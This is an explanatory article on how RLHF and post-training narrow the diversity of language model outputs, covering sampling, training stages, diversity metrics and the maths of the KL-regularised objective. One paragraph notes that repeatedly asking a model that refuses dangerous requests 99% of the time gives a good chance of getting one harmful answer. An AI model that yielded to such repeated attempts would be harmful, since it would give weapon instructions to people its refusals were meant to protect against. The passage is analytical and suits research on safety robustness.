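# How RLHF changes the variance of language model outputs in safety, factual, creative and reasoning tasks

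## What is output variance, and when is it wanted?

Output variance is how much a language model's answers differ when a user repeats the same prompt. Answers can differ because the software picks each word partly at random. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers people prefer, usually makes them more alike, as do several other stages of the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The size of the effect depends on the task, the training data and how variance is measured. Whether the reduction is a problem depends on what the user asked for.

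*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) sampled ten independent answers to each prompt from 20 models and counted how many were really different, meaning that a user who had read one would gain from reading another. The prompts allowed many answers, such as telling a riddle, listing a capital city in Africa or rolling an imaginary twenty-sided die. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers in ten and Claude 3 Opus 2.04. The eight authors also wrote their own answers, which varied more than those of most of the models, even though all eight worked or studied at one institution. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are out of date. Varied answers are no help if most of them are poor. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gave 6.74 distinct answers in ten but scored below GPT-4o on a combined measure of novelty and quality.

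### A distribution over answers

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, describe the process step by step. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one). The software draws a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then the product of the probabilities of its $n$ tokens:

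$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Most users see only one draw from this distribution. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models and found that they often draw five to ten answers to get a feel for a prompt. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts through ChatGPT by hand, hundreds of times. Sampling repeatedly is useful because a single answer can mislead badly. For example, one short biography of an invented historical figure looks original, but repeating the request many times shows that most of the figures are named Elara.

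Whoever runs the model can reshape the distribution at the moment of sampling, with a setting called temperature. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, give the standard formula. If the model assigns probability $q(w)$ to token $w$, then at temperature $t$ the software samples from

$$q_t(w) = \frac{q(w)^{1/t}}{\sum_{w'} q(w')^{1/t}}$$

At temperature $t = 1$, the model samples from the distribution it learned. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the split becomes 75 to 25 at $t = 2$ and roughly 99 to 1 at $t = 0.5$. As $t$ approaches zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches 100%.

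Raising the temperature can restore lost variety, but only to a point. It never changes the ranking of the tokens, and it makes all improbable tokens more likely, both those that would introduce a new idea and those that would ruin the sentence. Verine and colleagues argue that in most contexts the rules of grammar and sense allow only a small part of the vocabulary, while the model gives some probability to all of it. In the simplified case they analyse, raising the temperature typically brings in more of the good alternatives at first, but past a certain point coverage falls again because nonsense crowds them out. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that, with the open model OLMo, a temperature of about 1.9 brought the entropy of the output (a measure of spread) up to that of the training data. But more of the text fell outside the range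 of the real continuations, and a separate language model assigned it a lower probability than the real text.

Training acts at a different place. It changes $q$, the learned distribution that temperature then stretches or squeezes.

### From base model to assistant

Developers start with a base model, which they have trained only to predict text. The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's 2026 textbook, compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages of training, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

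The training that separates those two behaviours is called post-training, and it produces an instruct model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers token by token. This teaches the model to answer questions. A base model asked for the capital of France might instead respond by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy.

Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, which scores answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. In RLHF proper, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the one that training started from. A larger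 penalty weight, β, keeps the model closer to the reference and so limits how far it can change to earn a higher reward.

Many developers replace these last steps with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same objective but fits the language model to the preference pairs without a separate reward model. A newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), doesn't use human preferences and rewards answers that pass a check, such as whether a mathematical result is correct.

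The mix of training stages has changed a lot. According to the RLHF Book, OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) was trained in the classic order, with SFT on about 10,000 examples, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3 (2024) was trained on about a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs, followed by a small RLVR run on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1 was trained with a large RLVR stage early on, then another round of SFT, and finally a blend of verifiable and preference rewards. Leading commercial models now go through many rounds of training, but their makers keep the details private. People still call all of this "RLHF", which causes much of the confusion about variance.

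### What a before-and-after comparison measures

The easiest study to run compares samples from a base model and the instruct model built on it. The difference is real, but it reflects the combined effect of every training stage, the data in each stage, and the change of format from continuing a text to answering a question. SFT alone could account for a lot of it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that SFT with one target answer per prompt reaches its optimum when the target gets all of the probability on the training prompts, which requires no preference data.

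*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares four post-trained versions of the same base model, Llama 3.1, at two sizes: Tülu after SFT, Tülu after DPO, the full Tülu 3 recipe, and Meta's instruct model. Each model, including the base models, had to name a random whole number from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. The base models came fairly close to an even spread but leaned slightly towards 7. All four post-trained versions favoured 7, Meta's most of all, while the SFT version stayed closest to an even spread. Post-training therefore seems to have magnified an existing bias, and adjusting the temperature to account for differences in entropy did not remove it.

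None of the four versions that West and Potts call "aligned" went through reinforcement learning against a reward model of human preferences. Meta combined SFT, DPO and rejection sampling (generating many answers and keeping the best for further fine-tuning), and the reinforcement learning in Tülu 3 was RLVR. The experiment is therefore good evidence about post-training in general, but rather indirect evidence about RLHF in the strict sense.

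Checkpoints from the middle of the pipeline help more. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two lines of the open model family Olmo 3, one that reasons at length before it answers and one that answers directly. The finished models kept 38% and 34% of the base model's diversity of meaning, respectively, but the losses came at different stages. Nearly all of the reasoning line's loss came during SFT, on worked answers from just two teacher models. The direct line lost 38% of the base model's diversity during SFT and another 23 percentage points during DPO. This pipeline also contained no RLHF with a reward model.

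Some of the base model's variance consisted of wrong answers and stray web text, which are not worth keeping. To test RLHF fairly, researchers would compare the same model just before and just after the preference stage, using the same sampling settings, and check whether the answers that disappeared were any good.

### When sameness is a virtue

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort prompts into eight types by what should differ between two answers. When a prompt asks for the largest Spanish-speaking country, the answers should not differ. When it asks for any one Spanish-speaking country, every correct country is acceptable, but giving the same one ten times would be a small failure. Riddles should differ in theme or structure as well as in wording, and advice on a Mother's Day present should reflect different views of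 what makes a good one.

Mathematics falls in between, because the method can vary but the answer should not. Asked how many divisors 196 has, one run might factorise it as 2² × 7² and multiply 3 by 3, while another might list the pairs of factors, and both should get nine. The types appear to match ordinary judgement. In a study with 22 annotators, the half who used the definitions and the half who did not largely agreed on which answers were meaningfully different, though that test did not include mathematics.

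In a few tasks, success depends on being unpredictable. West and Potts had their models play hide-and-seek against an opponent that could see the model's probabilities and always searched the most likely spot. A player who hides at random wins about 85% of rounds. The larger base model won 75.5%, while Meta's instruct version of it won 31.0%.

Variance is least wanted in responses to dangerous requests. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can ask repeatedly. If a model refuses 99 times in 100, and each attempt is independent, a person who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Rare deviations that would be harmless in a story generator therefore matter a great deal here. A model can still vary its wording while behaving reliably, and the researchers whom Reif and colleagues interviewed likewise did not equate consistency with identical outputs.

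*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) tries to bring such cases into one scheme. It places answers on an axis from homogeneous to heterogeneous, and which end is better depends on the aim. In the epistemic context, the aim is to be correct, and variation counts as error or hallucination. In the interactional context, the aim is to be useful and engaging, and variation counts as creativity. In the societal context, the aim is to represent people and cultures fairly, and uniform answers erase minorities or reduce them to stereotypes. In the safety context, the aim is robustness, so developers want uniform behaviour.

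One prompt can fall under several of these at once. Dhingra's example is "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?" Factual accuracy requires the same verified facts about drugs and their interactions every time, and safety requires that no answer recommend a dangerous dose. But a range of options, including medicines and therapy, is more useful to the patient. Dhingra's solution is to vary the options while keeping the facts and safety limits fixed.

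The example is useful, but it blurs a distinction that Dhingra draws elsewhere between variety across answers and variety within one answer. A model that lists the same five treatments in all ten samples has almost no output variance, yet it may still serve the patient well. Variety within a single answer is often enough for an individual user. Variance across samples matters more when a developer draws many answers to choose among them, or when thousands of people ask the same model the same question and all get the same idea.

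Most experiments on variance deal with creative, factual, reasoning or safety tasks, which match Dhingra's contexts only roughly. Creative writing falls under the interactional context and refusals fall under safety. Factual questions and reasoning both fall under the epistemic context, which suits reasoning less well. Dhingra treats divergent chains of reasoning mainly as a source of error, while Jain and colleagues count different solution strategies as the useful kind of diversity. Jain and colleagues' view is more convincing, at least where someone can check the result, because a developer who samples sixteen attempts and keeps one that passes gains nothing if all sixteen make the same mistake. The societal context doesn't correspond to any one type of task and applies whenever a prompt touches on values, opinions or groups of people.

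The framework is a conceptual proposal with no experiments. It covers whether more or less variance is desirable for a given aim, but a model with little variance can still be wrong, such as by returning the same false date ten times out of ten. Dhingra also suggests that in standard training, safety and factual accuracy, which both favour sameness, reinforce each other and weaken creativity and representation. That is plausible, but it is based on a reading of other people's studies, and the framework deliberately leaves out training stages and sampling methods.

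Three questions therefore need evidence. How much variance does training remove, at which stage and in which tasks? How do researchers know, given that they use different measures and often don't separate the stages in their comparisons? And can someone use the remaining variance to change one behaviour without changing others?

The last of these is easy to confuse with the first. Dierking and colleagues distinguish default collapse, in which answers to neutral prompts come to express a single perspective, from a loss of in-context steerability, which is the ability to adopt another perspective when the prompt asks for it. An assistant may always suggest recipes with animal products by default, but this does little harm if it switches when the user mentions being vegan. Either problem can occur without the other, but both appeared when they deliberately trained models towards one side of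 a cultural disagreement.

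## How is output variance measured?

Researchers measure output variance by sampling several answers to a prompt and scoring how much they differ. The score depends on what counts as a difference. Two answers can share hardly any words but mean the same thing, or differ only by a "not" and mean the opposite. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) therefore scored the same answers separately for wording, meaning and logical agreement. Karouzos and colleagues later used the same three kinds of measure.

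Kirk and colleagues also distinguished per-input diversity, the variation among answers to one prompt, from cross-input diversity, the variation among answers to different prompts. Suppose a model answers each of $N$ prompts $K$ times. Let $O_i$ be the set of answers to prompt $i$, and $o_i$ the first answer in that set. For any diversity measure $D$,

$$\text{PerInput}_D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i) \qquad\qquad \text{CrossInput}_D = D(\{o_1, o_2, \dots, o_N\})$$

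The study sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. A model that always gives the same fitting answer to a given prompt has no per-input diversity, but its cross-input diversity can still be high because its answers differ between prompts. A model that gives the same answer to every prompt has neither kind of diversity. Cross-input diversity also depends on how varied the prompts are, so it is only comparable between models tested on the same prompts.

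### Wording

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. Distinct-n pools all the answers and divides the number of different n-grams, $U$, by the total number, $T$. It tends to fall as answers get longer, because any long text reuses common words. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) tries to correct for this by dividing by the number of different n-grams that random, uniform draws from a vocabulary of size $V$ would produce:

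$$\text{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left(1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)}$$

The correction is often small. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and sixteen answers of 300 tokens each, $T$ is 4,800 and the expected number is about 4,690, so the adjusted score is only 2% higher than the plain one. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) sets $V$ to the vocabulary size raised to the power $n$, which almost eliminates the correction for pairs of words or longer runs. An EAD score therefore still depends on answer length, and two papers that report EAD may have calculated it differently.

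Self-BLEU measures overlap instead. BLEU is a score from machine translation that counts how many of a text's n-grams also occur in a set of reference texts. For self-BLEU, each answer takes a turn as the text, with all the other answers as references:

$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \text{BLEU}\big(y_i, \{y_j\}_{j \neq i}\big)$$

Measures of wording can't distinguish a new idea from a paraphrase, so they can support the opposite conclusion from measures of meaning. In the Olmo 3 study, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), a measure of diversity in wording, rose after post-training from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final reasoning model on story prompts, while a measure of diversity in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

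### Meaning and logic

To compare meanings, researchers pass each answer through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors $e_i$ and $e_j$ serves as their similarity. The usual score is the mean distance over all pairs:

$$D_{\text{emb}} = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

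On the embedding-based measure of variance, a score of 0 means that all the answers have the same embedding. Papers often call this measure SBERT, after the Sentence-BERT embedding models. It handles paraphrase far better than n-gram counts do, but embedding similarity partly reflects topic, so "take the job" and "don't take the job" can score as similar. Embedding models also learn mostly from human-written text, so they may not work as well on the garbled output of a small base model.

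Natural-language-inference (NLI) diversity addresses the problem of opposite answers. A classifier reads a pair of texts and estimates the probability that one entails the other, contradicts it, or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues take the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction, average it over both orders of the pair to get $s_{ij}$, and compute

$$D_{\text{NLI}} = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}$$

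The natural language inference (NLI) score runs from 0, where every answer entails every other, through 1, where the answers are logically unrelated, to 2, where they all contradict each other. A high score is hard to interpret. If ten answers to a political question contradict each other, the model might be sampling from several coherent views or it might be incoherent, and Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which. NLI classifiers are trained on single sentences, so researchers have to split up long answers. Kirk and colleagues sampled sentences from the answers, while Karouzos and colleagues matched sentences by position. Matching by position makes little sense for two stories that tell the same events in a different order.

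### Counting kinds of answer

Averages over pairs don't show how many different answers there are. Another approach sorts the answers into clusters with the same meaning. If a share $p_c$ of the answers falls in cluster $c$, the semantic entropy in its simplest form is

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

The single-cluster rate is the share of prompts for which all the sampled answers fall in one cluster, making the entropy across clusters zero. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) uses this rate to find questions on which repeated sampling gives no information about whether the model is unsure.

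The Vendi score needs no clusters. It starts from a table of the similarities between all pairs of answers, divides every entry by $K$, and takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the resulting matrix, which describe how the answers group together. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

It equals 1 when all $K$ answers are identical and $K$ when no two have anything in common, so it measures the effective number of different answers.

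Suppose someone asks a model four times to suggest a hobby. Three answers recommend pottery in different words and one recommends chess. If similarity is 1 between two pottery answers and 0 between pottery and chess, three of the six pairs match, so the mean pairwise distance is 0.5. The clusters hold 75% and 25% of the answers, so the entropy is $-(0.75\ln 0.75 + 0.25\ln 0.25) = 0.56$ nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). Its exponential, 1.75, is the effective number of answers. The Vendi score is also 1.75, because the eigenvalues are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0.

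| Four answers | Kinds of answer | Mean pairwise distance | Entropy (nats) | Effective number (Vendi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Three the same, one different | 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.75 |
| Two of one, two of another | 2 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 2 |
| All different | 4 | 1 | 1.39 | 4 |

If training moved a model from the bottom row to the three-and-one case, the loss would be 50% by mean distance, 56% by effective number and 59% by entropy. Percentages of "diversity lost" are therefore not comparable between papers that use different measures. Similarities between real outputs also fall between 0 and 1, so the Vendi score and the entropy of the clusters usually differ. A paper's Vendi score and mean embedding distance may come from the same embeddings. They do in the Olmo 3 study, and Karouzos and colleagues warn that agreement between the two measures is not independent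 confirmation.

### Token entropy and the branching factor

All the measures so far need finished answers. Token entropy comes directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to the next token. If the model gives token $w$ the probability $q(w)$, the entropy at that step is $-\sum_w q(w)\ln q(w)$. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, average this over an answer of $L$ tokens and take the exponential, which they call the branching factor:

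$$B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} H_t\right)$$

Here $H_t$ is the expected entropy at step $t$. A branching factor of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Because the factor multiplies at every step, ten tokens allow about six continuations at a branching factor of 1.2 and about 60 billion at a branching factor of 12.

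Those two values are the most extreme case that Yang and colleagues report, and they compare the opening tokens of answers from an instruct model and its base model. Over whole answers, the base model's branching factor was roughly two to five times higher. The models were from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, and the gap reflects the combined effect of all post-training. To estimate the branching factor, they drew 50 answers per prompt. For short answers they computed the full entropy at each step, and for long ones they used the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens. This average takes much less computation and, as answers get longer, approaches the entropy-based value.

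The branching factor doesn't distinguish variation in meaning from variation in phrasing. A model that could answer either "The capital is Paris" or "Paris is the capital" has some token entropy but zero semantic entropy. The content of a long answer can also depend on one uncertain early token, such as "yes" or "no", when all the other tokens are nearly certain. The average branching factor would then be close to 1, even though the answers split evenly between opposite conclusions.

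### Variety or error?

A base model that gives four different answers to a sum is more diverse than an instruct model that gives the right answer four times. Quality-filtered diversity separates the removal of such errors from real narrowing by computing diversity twice, on all outputs ($D_a$) and on only the correct ones ($D_c$). If training lowers $D_a$ but doesn't change $D_c$, it has removed errors, whereas a drop in $D_c$ means that the correct answers have become more alike. Karouzos and colleagues found that the share of the diversity loss that remained among correct outputs ranged from less than 10% on one coding benchmark to 83% on a test of instruction following.

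The method requires a way to check answers and at least two correct answers per prompt. This creates a selection effect, because a weak base model produces two correct answers mostly on easy prompts, so its $D_c$ may cover a different set of questions from the instruct model's.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, combine quality and variety in a single number, which they call effective semantic diversity. Out of $K$ outputs, they count only the valid ones, count each meaning once, and divide by $K$:

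$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big|\{S(y_k) : V(y_k) = 1\}\big|}{K}$$

$V$ is 1 for a valid output, and $S$ gives an output's meaning. The main test uses code to avoid human or AI judges. It samples 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended programming prompts, which were written for the test and specify the input but not what the program should do with it. A program is valid if it runs without an error and returns something for every test input. Two programs have the same meaning if they return the same output for every test input.

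By an embedding measure, models looked much less diverse after preference training than after SFT alone, but by effective semantic diversity they looked more diverse. Although the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more among their valid programs, they wrote so many more valid programs that they still produced more different ones per 32 attempts. That count is the relevant one for a developer who wants a large set of working programs. The result is consistent with the finding that training narrows the distribution, because the extra programs come from a higher rate of valid output.

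The gain over SFT was clear for the models trained with reinforcement learning but not statistically significant for DPO alone. The reinforcement-learning models were all from the Tülu 3 family, so their reinforcement learning was RLVR, not RLHF. A program also counts as "valid" if it runs and returns a value, even if it is pointless.

Shypula and colleagues report the same pattern for stories, using 100 prompts and GPT-4.1 mini as the judge of both quality and similarity. The raw story scores in their appendix are hard to reconcile with that summary. The SFT model had higher effective diversity in five of nine matched comparisons with a model also trained with DPO and reinforcement learning. The chat versions of Llama 2, the only models in the set trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, scored below their base models in four of six comparisons. The evidence that preference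 tuning increases effective diversity is therefore much stronger for code than for stories.

NoveltyBench, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues that gave GPT-4o 2.88 distinct answers in ten, handles quality in another way. It has 1,100 prompts, 100 that its creators wrote and 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. Its first score, distinct_k, is the number of really different answers among $k$, so two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one. The second score imagines a user who reads the answers in order and asks for another with probability $p$, which the benchmark sets at 0.8:

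$$\text{utility}_k = \frac{n_1u_1 + p\,n_2u_2 + p^2\,n_3u_3 + \dots + p^{k-1}\,n_ku_k}{1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{k-1}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$ on a scale from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. In the hobby example, if all four answers have a quality of 10, the utility is 5.1 when chess comes last and 6.1 when it comes second. Four different hobbies of that quality would have a utility of 10. The quality scores come from a reward model trained on preferences, so they may favour the kind of answer that preference training encourages.

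The choice between these two ways of counting quality can affect whether larger models appear more diverse. On NoveltyBench, larger models in a family usually gave fewer distinct answers, and Gemma 2 had a higher utility at 2 billion parameters (4.63) than at 27 billion (3.77). Shypula and colleagues found that larger models generally had more effective diversity, on both code and stories. The two studies used different prompts, and quality also plays a different role in each, because small models often fail to write a valid program, whereas almost any model can suggest a holiday destination.

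### Settings that change the result

Kirk and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 for every model, although the base model's developers recommend 1, and also excluded the least likely tokens at each step. Both choices are defensible, but they make the two studies' raw scores impossible to compare. In Liu's experiments on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the single-cluster rate fell from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 38% at 1.5.

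Some measures change with the number of answers sampled, even if the model doesn't. Shypula and colleagues point out that the share of unique answers tends towards zero as the sample grows, because a model with a limited stock of ideas starts repeating them. They therefore switched to a pairwise measure when comparing only valid programs, whose number varied between models. The single-cluster rate also falls with more samples. If a model recommends pottery 75% of the time and chess otherwise, all the answers agree in 32% of sets of four but only 6% of sets of ten. In Liu's data, the rate fell only from 46% with three samples to 40% with ten, which suggests that on most of the questions where all three answers agreed, the model almost never gave a different answer.

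**Answer length.** Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually falls as an answer goes on, because each sentence narrows what can follow. A model that writes longer answers can therefore have a lower average branching factor even if it starts out equally uncertain. In the Olmo 3 study, length had less influence and did not explain the order of the models.

**Chat template.** Instruct models expect a prompt wrapped in special markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, while base models usually receive plain text. The markers themselves may reduce variety. Karouzos and colleagues cite *The Price of Format* (Yun et al., 2025) as evidence that templates cause some of the collapse. Yang and colleagues similarly found that a base model's branching factor dropped rapidly, without any further training, when they started its answer with a short phrase in the style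 of an assistant.

The share of questions on which a model's answers form a single cluster depends on how the answers are grouped. Liu found a single cluster on 40% of questions when grouping answers by shared pairs of words, and on 79% when grouping them by embedding similarity. Two embedding models gave 78% and 92% at the same similarity threshold of 0.85. The same cosine similarity can mean different things in different embedding models, so researchers need to check the threshold against human labels for each one. Rankings of language models may stay the same when the grouping method changes, but figures such as "40% of questions collapse" may not. Liu's paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and its figures still need replication.

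### Do the measures agree with people?

The classic test of diversity metrics is Tevet and Berant's *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2021). Kirk and colleagues cite it as evidence that their three measures align well with human ratings, while Zhang and colleagues cite it as showing that existing metrics often correlate poorly with human judgements of content. Both readings are possible because, according to Shypula and colleagues, Tevet and Berant tested whether metrics could detect both the variation that comes from raising the temperature and the diversity of human-written texts. On the human-written texts, neural metrics did worse than human judges.

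Human ratings of diversity are also imperfect. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) cites another finding from Tevet and Berant, that people often confuse variety with text quality when they rate diversity. It therefore used ratings from a language model instructed to reward variety only where the sentences stayed clear and fluent. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), human raters agreed with each other less about genre, tone and style than about quality. On those three features, the AI judge agreed with the combined human ratings slightly more than individual raters agreed with each other, partly because averaging removes individual raters' quirks.

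Newer validation studies are mostly small, and their conclusions can be stronger than their data support. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) compared an AI judge with people on 18 prompts and describes their ratings as highly correlated. Both preferred the answers from the paper's own training method on average, but the 18 pairs of scores it reports have a correlation of only about 0.4. The judge could therefore identify the more diverse system overall, but its scores only weakly predicted human ratings on individual prompts. *Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation* (2025) reports strong correlations between human ratings and every automatic metric it tried, including simple word overlap. However, the sampling methods it compared had BLEU scores from about 1 to 33 on one set of prompts, and almost any metric can correctly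 rank systems that differ this much.

Zhang and colleagues tried BLEU, ROUGE (another overlap score) and BERTScore (which compares embeddings of words), but all three diverged from their judgements of whether two answers were really different. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and used 1,000 of them to train a classifier, which agreed with the human labels on 79 of the remaining 100. With so few test pairs, the true agreement rate could easily be eight points higher or lower. NoveltyBench uses the classifier to compare each new answer with one random member of each existing cluster, and puts the answer in the first cluster that matches, so one mistake can merge two ideas or split one. Averaging over 1,100 prompts removes much of this noise but does not correct a systematic tendency to merge or split ideas.

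*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared diversity scores from an AI judge, from embeddings and from n-grams across 60 experimental conditions. The scores agreed only moderately, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.67. N-gram scores were close to their maximum once the judge rated a set of answers 2 or 3 out of 5 for diversity, while embedding distance kept rising up to the top rating. N-gram scores can therefore detect when a model repeats itself almost word for word, but they can't distinguish a moderately varied set of answers from a very varied one.

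## Why would training on preferences narrow a model's outputs?

The RLHF objective favours answers that are more uniform than the raters' own choices, even if the reward model is accurate and training works perfectly. With common settings, if a modest majority of raters prefer one answer to another, the ideal trained model will almost always give the preferred one. Real training runs can fall short of that ideal or narrow the outputs in ways the objective doesn't require. Raters also tend to prefer familiar text, which narrows the outputs further.

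### The optimum of the objective

For a fixed prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the reference model's probability, and $r(y)$ the reward. RLHF maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the reference, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

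Without the KL penalty, a model maximizes its reward by giving the highest-scoring answer every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that this would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, and that developers still wouldn't want a language model that produced only one text.

With the penalty, the optimum has an exact formula, and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof. Consider the distribution

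$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\ln Z$. If this replaces the reward in $J$, the reference model cancels out and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

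The term $\beta\ln Z$ is the same for every model. The remaining sum is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, which is never negative, so $J$ is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

The optimum, known as a Gibbs distribution, is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change this distribution, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. DPO has the same optimum because it has the same objective. SFT has a different objective, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that SFT can leave a model less varied or more varied than the example answers it was trained on, depending on the model and the data.

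### From a 60% majority to 98%

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives each half the time, and 60% of raters prefer A. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

For this to equal 60%, the reward gap must be $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.405. At the optimum, the odds of A over B are then $\exp(0.405/\beta)$, or $1.5^{1/\beta}$.

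| β | Odds of A over B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69.2% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88.4% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 to 1 | 98.3% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 to 1 | 99.97% |

Four in ten raters prefer B. At β = 1, the model gives each answer as often as raters prefer it, so it gives B 40% of the time. At β = 0.1, it gives B less than 2% of the time.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general result for two answers. If a share $p$ of raters prefers $y$, the optimum is

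$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$$

The reported usual range of β is 0.01 to 0.1, which raises each answer's share of rater preferences to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers, then at β = 0.1 the model has about a one-in-a-million chance of giving the other.

The match between model and raters at β = 1 also requires a reference model that gives both answers equally often. If the reference gave A only 10% of the time, the optimal model would give A 14% of the time at β = 1 and 86% at β = 0.1. The two answers would be equally likely at a β of about 0.18. As β falls, variety can therefore increase at first, because a rare answer that raters like becomes more likely, and then decrease.

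The KL penalty is the only part of the objective that favours variety, so Slocum and colleagues are slightly misleading when they blame it for the loss of diversity. The penalty combines a bonus for entropy, which rewards spreading out, with a bonus for answers that are likely under the reference model. The problem is that its weight, β, is small compared with the reward and controls both bonuses. A developer who wants more spread must also accept a stronger pull towards the reference model, unless the training method separates the two weights, as Slocum and colleagues' own method does.

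*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in which nearly all probability falls on one or a few kinds of answer. Its proof shows that the optimum gives some probability to every answer the reference model could produce. This is correct, but that probability can be too small to matter in practice. In the 60/40 example at β = 0.01, the chance of getting B is about one in 400 quadrillion.

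### Why equally good answers keep their old ratio

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask whether the optimum gives high probability to all the high-reward answers. They compare any two answers by dividing one probability by the other, so that $Z$ cancels:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

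If the reference model gives two answers equally often, a small difference in reward can almost eliminate one of them. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

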